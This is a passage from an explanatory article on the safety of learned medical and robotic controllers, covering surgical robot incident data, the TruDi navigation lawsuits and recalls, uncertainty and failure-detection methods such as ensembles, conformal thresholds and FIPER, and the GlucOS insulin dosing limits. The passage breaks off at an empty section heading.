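The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The other 1,028 had no clear type. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period, so about 0.6% led to a report of any kind.

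The database includes deaths that the robot may not have caused. Alemzadeh and colleagues individually read 86 death reports from before 2013. The people who filed them attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, 10 to the patient's history and 6 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The other 27 reports included no usable cause. By contrast, 254 of 410 injury reports from the same years (62%) involved a device malfunction.

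In these counts from Alemzadeh and colleagues, the faults that injured people were mostly different from the ones that stopped operations. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injury reports | Death reports | Switched to non-robotic surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | 38 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | 18 |
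| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | 330 |
| Loss or blurring of video | 275 | 18 | 0 | 145 |

A system error here means that the robot's safety mechanisms detected a fault they couldn't correct, so the team had to restart the robot or stop using it. Arcing, by contrast, could burn tissue while the operation continued. The 1,078 reports of "unintended operation" include instruments that the robot failed to recognise or that didn't work, as well as instruments that moved without a command.

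Across all the reports, teams restarted the system in 334 cases, switched to conventional surgery in 780 and rescheduled the operation in 270. Some teams did more than one of these. In 1,019 cases someone found the malfunction before the operation began, but teams rarely postponed these operations.

From 2007 to 2013, the reports included 52.2 deaths per 100,000 operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, against 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Switches to conventional surgery were three times as common in the first group, while the difference in injuries (91.0 against 71.5) could be due to chance. Heart surgery is dangerous with or without a robot, and surgeons in these fields also used robots less and so had less practice with them. The reports alone are not enough to separate these explanations. The number of heart, chest, head and neck operations is also a rough estimate,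 which the researchers made by subtracting the other specialties from the manufacturer's total.

*Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery* (Hsieh and Huang, 2025) found 66,651 reports from January 2015 to June 2025, for an estimated 15.9 million operations. There were 55.2 reported injuries and 3.1 reported deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 83.4 for injuries and deaths together in the earlier study. The lower rate is not clear evidence of improvement, because the earlier study divided by US operations and the 15.9 million looks like a worldwide total. Hospitals abroad may be less likely to report to a US agency.

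Hsieh and Huang also found that the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, had 30 times the reported injury rate of the X and Xi models but only six times the reported death rate. The two ratios might be closer if the SP were simply that much more dangerous. Differences in patients or reporting habits could account for some of the gap, and Hsieh and Huang call for registries that follow patients from the time of surgery.

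The manufacturer's data suggest that MAUDE misses many aborted operations. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, summarises a conference talk on all 1,835,192 operations with the X and Xi in 2022. Teams aborted 0.07% of them, or about 70 per 100,000, whereas Hsieh and Huang found 2.1 per 100,000 in MAUDE. The first rate is about 33 times the second, though the two sources cover different models and years and may define an aborted operation differently. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled published studies and estimated that malfunctions caused injuries in about one in 10,000 operations.

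### Faults that combine

Alemzadeh and colleagues read several of the injury and death reports in depth and often found no single root cause. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic component failed and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The team had too little training in handling such errors. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of switching to conventional surgery. The operation ran very long, the carbon dioxide holding the body cavity open escaped, and the patient was injured.

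The robot's safety mechanism worked in this case, in that it detected the fault and stopped the robot. But stopping is safe only if what follows is safe, and here the team had to make a decision mid-operation that it had not practised. If the team had switched promptly to conventional surgery, the component failure might only have interrupted the procedure.

Varshney and Alemzadeh add the patient's medical history as a third factor. A delay that one patient tolerates may harm someone with a weak heart.

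Such combinations are hard to foresee because there are so many of them. Suppose a safety team lists 20 instrument faults, 20 things a surgeon might do and 20 patient conditions. The team can examine these 60 items one at a time, but taking one from each list gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, even before considering the order or timing of events. If the 10,624 reports were spread evenly, each combination would have little more than one, and in reality most reports concern a few common faults. An incident can therefore be an unknown unknown even when the team has listed every part of it.

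With a learned controller, each combination would also include what the model does in that situation. The model's training data would have the same gaps as the reports.

### TruDi before and after machine learning

The best-known reports about surgical equipment that uses machine learning concern TruDi, a navigation system for operations in the sinuses, which lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries. TruDi displays the tip of the surgeon's instrument on a scan of the patient's head, and the surgeon steers the instrument. In control terms, the software estimates the state and the surgeon is the controller.

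TruDi went on sale in 2018 without machine learning. The FDA's January 2020 clearance, which Innolitics reproduces, describes how TruDi finds the instrument. A pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and software calculates the position from that current. Before the operation, the surgeon aligns the scan with the patient's head (registration). A tracker on the forehead corrects for movement.

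In 2021 Acclarent, the manufacturer's distributor and then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced two machine-learning features, described in Surgical Robotics Technology's *Acclarent Launches First AI-Powered ENT Navigation Technology*. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan so the system can warn the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. TruPath calculates the shortest path that reaches a target without crossing bone.

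Reuters investigated what followed in a February 2026 story, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports alleged that TruDi had given surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

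The same surgeon, then a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both stroke patients. Both patients sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit alleges that the product was "arguably safer" before the software changes. The other alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and went ahead despite the surgeon's warning of unresolved problems. Reuters could not verify the allegations, including whether he gave the warning.

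Acclarent denies the allegations and has told the courts that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, said the reports show only that TruDi was in use during an operation in which an adverse event took place. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. The lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published.

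### Does the rise in reports implicate the AI?

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the annual number. More operations might explain much of this rise, but Reuters gave no figures for how many were performed. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would have stayed about the same. Such an increase in use is plausible for a new product, but there is no direct evidence that it happened.

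The mix of operations may have changed too. The 2020 clearance extended TruDi's use from sinus surgery to surgery at the base of the skull, where a small error can do more damage. The count of 100 is also uncertain, because the FDA doesn't confirm the reports and sometimes receives several about one incident.

Publicity can also raise the number of reports. The annual rate of reports about the da Vinci averaged about 550 per 100,000 operations from 2004 to 2011 and reached about 1,000 in 2013, after the manufacturer had changed its reporting practices and the press had covered safety concerns. Reported injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly level. Lawsuits and recalls could have similarly increased the number of reports about TruDi.

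Some of those recalls also involved ordinary faults that could send an instrument to the wrong place. In November 2021, soon after the AI launch, Acclarent recalled 1,543 TruDi suction instruments because of incorrect calibration. The recall notice on RegDataLab (2021) lists carotid artery damage and cerebrospinal fluid leaks among the possible results. RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction* (2019) records calibration problems from before the AI launch. A third recall, in September 2023, was issued because software displayed the tip of one scraping instrument in the wrong place. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention machine learning.

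Other navigation systems have the same problems. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) counted 1,873 MAUDE reports about them from 2016 to 2020, before TruDi had AI. Imprecision was the most common malfunction, and leaks of cerebrospinal fluid were the most common harm. In an overlapping set of reports, *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) found that the odds of a leak were about 16 times as high with imprecision as with other device problems. That estimate rests on only 14 leaks, so the true ratio could be from about 4 to 74. Inaccurate navigation is therefore a plausible cause of the TruDi injuries, but it can happen without machine learning.

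TruDi's design also weakens the case against the AI. Most of the reports allege errors in the instrument's location, which comes from magnetic tracking and registration. When the FDA cleared a new version in 2023, the manufacturer listed the tracking technology as unchanged. But a learned component could still mislead a surgeon about where the anatomy is. If TruSeg marked a carotid artery a few millimetres from its true position, the warning would come late even with perfect tracking. A software update could also accidentally disrupt an older function.

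The rise in reports justifies investigating TruDi, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the AI did, if any. Integra's statement has a similar weakness. MAUDE reports can't show causation, so their failure to show it is very weak evidence that the AI is safe.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are somewhat more consistent than incident reports, since a company has to identify a fault before it can correct one. In a letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised devices that use AI to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after the device was authorised, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. The Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News also covers the letter.

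One possible reason is that most AI devices reach the US market without tests on patients. A manufacturer can instead show that its product is substantially equivalent to an older one, which may have had no AI. The clearance for the 2023 version of TruDi, which Innolitics also reproduces, relied on bench tests and simulated use and included no clinical data. If some faults appear only in use, one would expect early recalls.

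Still, devices with AI can be recalled for reasons other than the AI, as TruDi's miscalibrated suction tubes illustrate. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices in the agency's list of AI products. At least 115, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Most of the rest may concern other problems, but hospitals often can't tell whether an algorithm produced a wrong reading on a screen.

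### Data that would establish cause

The most basic missing figure for TruDi is the number of operations, broken down by software version and by whether the surgeon had the AI features switched on. Researchers could use it to compare injury rates instead of counts. They would also have to allow for differences between patients and surgeons, since surgeons may use the newest features for their hardest cases.

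A randomised trial would deal with that problem but would have to be very large. If one operation in 1,000 leads to a major complication and the AI doubles that rate, a trial would need about 23,500 operations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. For the same reason, it is also hard to show in a trial that navigation makes surgery safer. *Skull-Base Surgery* cites a meta-analysis in which major complications were much less common with navigation (an odds ratio of 0.36), but *Evidence and evidence gaps in therapies of nasal obstruction and rhinosinusitis* found no trial that had convincingly confirmed such a benefit. MAUDE cannot show this benefit either, because people do not report injuries that a device prevented.

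Measuring the navigation error directly would take far fewer patients, because it can be measured in every operation and injuries are rare. *Semi-Quantitative Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (Allen, Talmadge and Citardi, 2024) reports 98 such measurements of TruDi in 20 patients. Surgeons estimated the error at up to eight points in the sinuses, and the researchers reconstructed each position from the system's logs. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), Citardi says that the real-world error of navigation systems is more than 1.5 mm and that some surgeons report over 3 mm. TruDi's average error in the simulated operations for its 2023 clearance was 1.2 mm.

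Logs could also help investigators explain individual injuries. If TruDi saved the tracking data, the scan and the AI's labels from an operation, investigators could replay it to see where the screen showed the instrument, and ask independent surgeons to mark the artery on the same scan. They would suspect tracking, registration or calibration if only the instrument's position was wrong, and the learned component if only the label was wrong. If both were right, they would have to look at what the surgeon saw and did. In the two Texas cases, a court order keeps the surgeon's records and the material supporting the claims from the public.

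## Can a learned controller tell when it does not know?

Logs can help explain an injury afterwards, but a controller that detected the limits of its own model while running could raise an alarm before anyone was hurt. Most learned models don't signal when they have reached those limits. A glucose forecaster, for example, outputs a number for any set of readings, with no indication of whether its training data held thousands of similar cases or none.

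Researchers have several ways to score how far to trust a learned controller's output. All of these scores measure ignorance indirectly, through something that usually accompanies it, such as disagreement between models or distance from the training data.

### Disagreement between models

The most direct method is to train several models and compare their answers. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the standard version. A developer trains the same kind of neural network several times on the same data, five times by default, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time. The trained copies give nearly the same answer where data are plentiful, but tend to disagree where data are missing, because the random start has more influence there.

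For each input, copy *m* outputs a prediction μ*ₘ* and a variance σ*ₘ*², its estimate of how widely real outcomes scatter around that prediction. The ensemble's prediction μ\* is the average of the *M* predictions, and its total variance is

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2$$

The usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is the mean of the predicted variances, and the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the predicted means. This is the earlier entropy formula with variance in place of entropy, and Young's objection applies to it too.

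Suppose five models predict a pump wearer's glucose half an hour ahead. On an ordinary afternoon they predict 118, 121, 119, 122 and 120 mg/dL. The mean is 120, the variance (the average squared difference from the mean) is 2, and the standard deviation is 1.4. On another day they predict 70, 160, 95, 140 and 110. The mean is 115, the variance is 1,020, and the standard deviation is about 32. If every model also predicts a scatter of 10 mg/dL (a variance of 100), adding the variances gives a total standard deviation of about 10 on the first day and 33 on the second.

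The two means are almost equal, so a controller that used only the mean would give almost the same dose on both days. But on the second day one of the models predicts that the wearer will be close to hypoglycaemia, and a pump designed to be cautious could withhold insulin until the next reading.

### When all the models are wrong together

Now suppose that the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high. The five models again predict 118, 121, 119, 122 and 120, while the wearer's true glucose is heading for about 60. The standard deviation is still 1.4. Adding more models would not expose the error, because they would have different random starts but receive the same false readings.

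The models in an ensemble can also make the same error. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data for which they knew the true curve. In a region where the curve bent sharply and the data had almost no noise, all the networks missed the curve in much the same way. The ensemble's epistemic estimate stayed low there, and the error appeared in the aleatoric estimate instead, as if the data had been noisy.

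An ensemble also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having only one data set. Jiménez and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by drawing 20 data sets and training 10 networks on each, and the predictions varied more than the ensemble's. Training each network on a different random resample of the data to capture this uncertainty still gave estimates that were too low in their experiments, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles perform worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

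Jiménez and colleagues advise treating these estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical uses. For a pump, disagreement is therefore a reason for caution, but agreement isn't evidence that a dose is safe.

### Bayesian approximations and Gaussian processes

In principle, a Bayesian model would consider every set of network weights that fits the data and average their predictions according to each set's probability. The exact calculation takes too much computation for networks of useful size. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout, a technique many developers already used, can approximate it with much less computation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training to reduce overfitting, and developers normally stop using it when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes the same input through the network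 many times with different units missing, and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty score.

Gal and Ghahramani tested Monte Carlo dropout on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using networks to extrapolate far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With dropout on, the value was still absurd, but the wide spread of the predictions gave a user grounds to ignore it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later found in their own tests that ensembles did as well as Monte Carlo dropout or better.

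The theory behind the dropout method links it to Gaussian processes, an older statistical model in which uncertainty grows with distance from the data by construction. The designer chooses a covariance function, which sets how closely the outcomes at two inputs should resemble each other. Suppose that before any data arrive the model's standard deviation for glucose is *s*. After one exact measurement, whose correlation with the outcome at a new input is ρ, the standard deviation at the new input is

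$$s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

With *s* at 40 mg/dL, a correlation of 0.95 reduces the uncertainty to about 12 mg/dL, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves it at almost 40. A dosing model should behave this way, but the designer decides what counts as near. If the covariance function compares only glucose levels and recent doses, it will treat the night after a hard run like any other night. The exact calculation is also slow with large data sets, since doubling the number of examples takes about eight times the work.

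### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether an input is out-of-distribution, without asking what any model predicts from it. A common score uses the features *e*(*x*), the internal numbers that a network computes from an input just before it gives its answer. If μ is the average of these features over the training data and Σ records how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

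$$D^2(x) = (e(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu)$$

Because of Σ, this distance can flag an odd combination of ordinary values. For example, low glucose and a large amount of active insulin may each be common in a data set but rarely occur together. For classifiers, an even simpler score is the confidence in the best answer, with low confidence taken as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that neither score measures what its users want to know. A network trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what sets both apart from an aeroplane, so it may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence. In one experiment, they trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Using the Mahalanobis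 score to separate dogs from familiar pictures gave a result of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The confidence score can mislead, because it is low for an ambiguous picture of a familiar kind and may be high for an unfamiliar picture. Gal and Ghahramani had already shown that a classifier can assign a probability of nearly 1 to an input far from its training data. According to Li, Lu and colleagues, larger models, ensembles and Bayesian methods do not fix the underlying mismatch.

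Their case is strong for the task they set, deciding whether an input comes from a new distribution. But a controller needs a warning when it is going to fail, even in a familiar situation, and it can ignore a new situation that it handles well. The more useful test of a controller's score is therefore how well the score predicts failure.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Someone must choose a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. Developers seldom have many recorded failures, because causing them on purpose could damage the robot or hurt someone. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only successful runs. With 19 such runs and a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, it works as follows.

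1. Record the score throughout each of the 19 runs.
2. Keep only the highest score from each run, its peak.
3. Sort the 19 peaks from smallest to largest.
4. For *M* runs and a tolerated rate δ, take the peak in position *k* as the threshold, where

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil = \lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$$

During use, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the 18th smallest of the 19 peaks. If a 20th successful run comes from the same process, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when ranked with the other 19. Only the top two places set off the alarm, so the chance of a false alarm on that run is 2 in 20, or 10%. This result does not depend on how the score works or what its values look like.

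The bound applies to the chance of a false alarm in each run. If a run is one day on an insulin pump, 10% means about three false alarms a month. Tighter limits need more data, and a 1% limit requires at least 99 successful runs. The 10% is also an average over all sets of 19 runs that the developers might have recorded. About one set in 12 would give a threshold with an actual false alarm rate above 20%.

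Conformal calibration doesn't bound the rate of missed failures, because it uses only successful runs. A score made of random numbers would satisfy the same 10% bound on false alarms, yet it would catch only about 10% of failures if failed runs lasted as long as successful ones. The calibration also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. A worn gripper, a drifting sensor or a different patient breaks that assumption, and these are among the conditions in which a monitor matters most.

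### Does uncertainty predict a robot's failure?

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn by imitation. FIPER raises an alarm only when two scores are both high over a short window of recent steps.

One FIPER score measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. FIPER trains a network on images from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second network, which has fixed random weights. The two networks' outputs match on similar images and tend to differ on others, so the score is the difference between their outputs.

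The other score measures how uncertain the controller is about its next few movements. The controller can generate many different plans from the same image, and FIPER sorts the planned hand positions into small boxes and calculates their entropy. Variance would be misleading because it can be large even when all the plans are good. If the plans all pass an obstacle safely, half on the left and half on the right, the variance is large, but the entropy stays low because the plans fall into two tight groups.

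The researchers tested FIPER on five tasks. Three were simulated: pushing blocks into boxes of the matching colour, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped piece into place. The other two, on real robots, were folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair to a target. The researchers changed object sizes, positions or other conditions in most test runs to provoke failures. They calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and compared three ways of setting the thresholds.

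| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time of alarm (share of the longest allowed run) | Covered by the conformal bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate threshold for each time step | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | No |
| Conformal band that varies over time | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | Yes |
| Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | Yes |

The headline detection rate of 91% comes from the only version without a guarantee. The versions with a guarantee still had more false alarms than they were set to tolerate. Averaged over tolerated rates from 1% to 10% (5.5% on average), their observed rates were 13% and 16%. The altered test conditions probably explain much of the gap, since they break the assumption that new runs resemble old ones. The researchers also used the same runs for calibration and for training the image score, which the proof does not strictly allow.

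FIPER still did better than four earlier detectors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 78%, compared with 61% to 69% for the others. Three of them also raised alarms later on average. The fourth, which measures the distance from clusters of familiar images, was faster but raised a false alarm in 76% of successful runs.

Whether a 35% false alarm rate is acceptable depends on how often the robot fails. Roughly half of the test runs failed. If only 10 runs in 1,000 failed, FIPER would catch about nine of those failures and raise about 350 false alarms.

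### A clock as a rival detector

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) exposed a further problem with the accuracy figures by testing a detector that has no sensors. The detector counts the steps since the run began and raises an alarm when the run has lasted longer than successful runs usually do. In most of these tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing robot continues until time is up. Long runs are therefore likely to be failures, and they also give any score more time to cross its threshold, which improves its measured accuracy.

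Li, Fan and colleagues applied FIPER's calibration to the clock, using FIPER's data. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of the five tasks. On the T-pushing task it reached 97%, against 71% for FIPER, mainly because it raised far fewer false alarms. They then confirmed the cause in 816 new runs of a robot-control model called GR00T. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's score from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 96.5%.

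Römer, Kobras and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They noted that scores summed over a whole run detect failures largely by the run's length, which is why FIPER uses a short window. They also reported a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. On that measure, the clock was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on the stacking and pretzel tasks.

A better test of foresight compares only runs that are still going at the same moment, because elapsed time then can't help predict which will fail. A quarter of the way through the longest run, FIPER's balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%, was 55% for sorting, 60% for stacking, 53% for the T and 67% for the pretzel. Too few chair runs were left to judge. FIPER's scores contain some early information about failure, though much less than one would infer from the 78% figure. A surgeon would also notice when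 a stitch was taking twice as long as usual, so a monitor has to provide information beyond elapsed time.

There is also no good figure for the delay between the start of a failure and the alarm. The times in the table are measured from the beginning of the task, so an alarm at 0.30 may have come well before the robot's decisive mistake or some time after it.

### Dropped cables in a data centre

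*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts what a robot's cameras and joint sensors will register next. The network was trained only on normal runs. It also outputs a spread for each compressed image it predicts, and the average spread is the score for detecting failures.

The main test used a two-armed robot to plug in cables in a data centre, and the most common failure was a dropped cable. A technician, not a learned controller, steered the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, so the experiment shows how well the model detects abnormal runs, not whether a controller can detect its own epistemic uncertainty.

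The monitor correctly classified 95.1% of failed runs and 87.9% of normal ones, averaged over 32 splits of the calibration data. The best baseline, logpZO, which estimates how probable the robot's state is under normal operation, reached 91.3% and 86.8%. It used about 10 million trainable parameters, while the world model used fewer than 600,000. The other learned baselines detected about half of the failures, and a measure of how smoothly the robot moved detected a quarter.

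These percentages come from nine failed runs and seven normal ones. The lead over logpZO is about a third of one failure. Even a monitor that caught all nine failures could have a true detection rate as low as 66%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. At the chosen setting, random scores should have passed roughly 85% of normal runs but passed 55% on average, which shows how unstable such small samples are.

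Ward and colleagues did not measure warning times either. They report that the monitor can calculate its score more than nine times a second. In one run they describe in detail, the score rose steeply before the cable fell, but it also rose during several abandoned attempts to grasp a cable, which were not failures.

The method's success is somewhat surprising. Its score is one network's own estimate of spread, which corresponds to the aleatoric term in the ensemble formula, and nothing in the training forces that estimate to be large for inputs the network has never seen. In these tests the estimate was larger for such inputs, and it was more reliable than the network's prediction error, which caught 87.5% of failures. Whether this holds for other robots is an open question.

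### Harmless surprises and computing time

A monitor that reacts to every unfamiliar input will interrupt a controller that is working well. Ward and colleagues warn that a new background colour might set off their alarm. The problem grows as controllers improve, because a more capable robot handles more situations that were not in its training data.

Measuring disagreement about what to do is a promising approach. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot controller twice on the same data in different orders, then scored how much the two copies' plans disagreed. In simulated tasks and in real ones involving bowls and a toy brick, 81% of successful runs passed without an alarm, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that used only the images, one of them taken from FIPER. The score's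 balanced accuracy was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. The researchers did not compare it with an alarm based only on elapsed time.

The extra copies take time to run. On the real robot, two copies added 89 milliseconds to each planning step and reached 73% balanced accuracy, while four added 251 milliseconds and reached 78%. A faster version, which replaced the second copy with the original network plus random noise in its weights, added 29 milliseconds and reached 68%. A quarter-second delay makes no difference to a pump that doses every five minutes, but a car at motorway speed travels more than seven metres in that time.

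Alarms can still come late when the calculation is faster. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports 79% accuracy on nine simulated household tasks, the best of the methods it compared. Its alarms were also the earliest, but on average they came 47% of the way through the longest allowed run.

### Dangerous situations that look familiar

Inputs that look ordinary are the hardest cases for all these scores. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes "look simple" but are difficult for the robot, for example because of how objects behave on contact. An image score may fail to flag such a scene, and so may a set of models that all make the same error on it.

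A monitor can sometimes detect such a case from what happens next. In a simulated version of the T-pushing task, Ward and colleagues reduced the friction under the T. The T looked exactly the same but slid differently, and the world model's uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs. This works because a push has an almost immediate effect that the camera can record.

With insulin, a monitor has much less information to work with, because the effect is so delayed. And if the sensor is off by a constant amount, the readings will still rise and fall as predicted.

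## How can a controller be designed so that its errors do less harm?

A monitor can miss a failure, and with insulin it may detect one only after the dose has been delivered. Designers can also limit the damage from an undetected error. In GlucOS, a research dosing system built by Venugopalan and colleagues, a learned model may propose any dose, but a much simpler program limits how much of it the pump delivers.

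### An allowance for early insulin

GlucOS runs two dosing models every five minutes. The predictive model is a neural network meant to detect a meal early and give insulin before glucose has risen far. The reactive model uses only recent sensor readings, the pump's recorded doses, and a standard estimate of how much insulin is still active. Each model outputs a proposed delivery rate for the next 30 minutes.

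A given amount of food needs a given amount of insulin, so all correct dosing algorithms give about the same total over a full cycle of digestion. A good predictive model differs from a reactive one mainly in giving the insulin sooner. GlucOS therefore calculates how much more insulin the predictive model has given over the past three hours than the reactive model would have, and limits this excess to three hours' worth of the wearer's background insulin.

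Suppose the wearer needs one unit of background insulin an hour, so the allowance is 3 units. If the predictive model is already 2.6 units ahead of the reactive model, GlucOS caps the next dose at the reactive dose plus 0.4 units. If the expected meal arrives, the early insulin covers it. If there is no meal, the reactive model withholds insulin, and the glucose the body keeps producing uses up the excess.

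The allowance makes an overdose smaller but not harmless. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that one unit lowers the wearer's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and that insulin acts evenly over four hours. Suppose the wearer's glucose is 110 mg/dL when the model wrongly gives all 3 units at once, and the pump then stops for three hours to compensate. Glucose would still fall to about 54 mg/dL before recovering, because the withheld insulin would have taken hours to act. The allowance also becomes available again as old doses pass out of the three-hour window, so a faulty model can then give more insulin.

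The pump can impose further limits. *Security, extensibility, and redundancy in the Metabolic Operating System* (King, 2024) describes the predecessor to GlucOS, in which the software adjusts a delivery rate instead of ordering separate doses, so accidentally sending a command twice has no extra effect. The pump hardware caps the rate, normally at four times the background rate. Each command expires after 30 minutes, and the pump then returns to the background rate. For the same wearer, a mistaken command at the maximum rate followed by a lost connection would deliver 1.5 units too much.

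GlucOS also checks the driver, the software that translates its commands into messages for the pump. When Venugopalan and colleagues attached a pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver to add, drop and change commands, the check detected every alteration.

### The cost of the allowance in simulation

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the allowance on 21 virtual patients. The figures are the average share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

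| Virtual patients | Reactive model alone | Predictive model alone | Predictive model with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| All | 82.5% | 88.4% | 86.8% |

The allowance reduced the predictive model's advantage by 1.6 percentage points on average, leaving about three quarters of it. For adolescents, only 0.4 of the 3.3 points remained.

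The researchers then made the predictive model give ten times its usual dose. Every virtual patient was hypoglycaemic the whole time without the allowance, but they spent 78.2% of the time in range with it. When the model gave a tenth of its usual dose, the allowance raised time in range from 23.3% to 73.9%.

These are large improvements, but 78.2% still leaves more than five hours a day out of range, and the average doesn't show how much of that time was spent with low glucose rather than high. The tests also used only extreme errors. A model that overdosed slightly, and mostly at night, might stay within its allowance.

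### Comparing the model with the body

The reactive model depends on an estimate of the wearer's insulin sensitivity, so a sudden change in the body can make the baseline unsafe too. GlucOS checks for this with what its designers call a biological invariant, a condition that should hold as long as the body responds to insulin as calculated:

$$\Delta G_C - \Delta G_A \le T$$

Here Δ*G_C* is the change in glucose over 30 minutes that the software calculated from the insulin doses, Δ*G_A* is the actual change, and *T* is 30 mg/dL. A fall counts as negative. If the software calculated a fall of 20 and glucose fell by 60, the left side is −20 − (−60) = 40, and GlucOS stops automated insulin delivery. Delivery resumes if the condition holds again within two hours. Otherwise GlucOS alerts the wearer and switches to manual dosing. GlucOS does nothing when glucose is higher than calculated, because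 food could explain it and high glucose is less immediately dangerous.

The check is designed for large, fast changes, such as hard exercise or a pump needle that has hit a vein, and it can miss slower ones. In the earlier example of a wearer who had exercised, the software assumed that one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL when the true figure was 75. If the 2.8 units act evenly over four hours, 0.35 units act in each half hour, and the calculation for that half hour is off by only about 9 mg/dL. The condition would still hold as glucose fell to 40 mg/dL.

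Sensor error causes the opposite problem. The software can't observe the true change in glucose, and the designers assume that each reading may be off by up to 10%. The check therefore uses a worst case, 0.9 times the later reading minus 1.1 times the earlier one. With a steady reading of 160, this gives a fall of 32, so the check fails unless the software had calculated a fall of at least 2. Some alarms at higher glucose levels could come from this allowance for sensor error even when the person's glucose hasn't changed.

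In the first version of their paper, Venugopalan and colleagues tested the invariant on virtual patients. The simulator could not change a patient's sensitivity, so they gave the software wrong sensitivity values. Average time in range was 57.6% without the invariant and 80.5% with it. But once the system switched to manual dosing, the virtual patients used the correct sensitivity, because the researchers assumed that real users would know theirs. Some of the improvement therefore came from information that the controller lacked. The current version of the paper omits this test.

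### What the verified code guarantees

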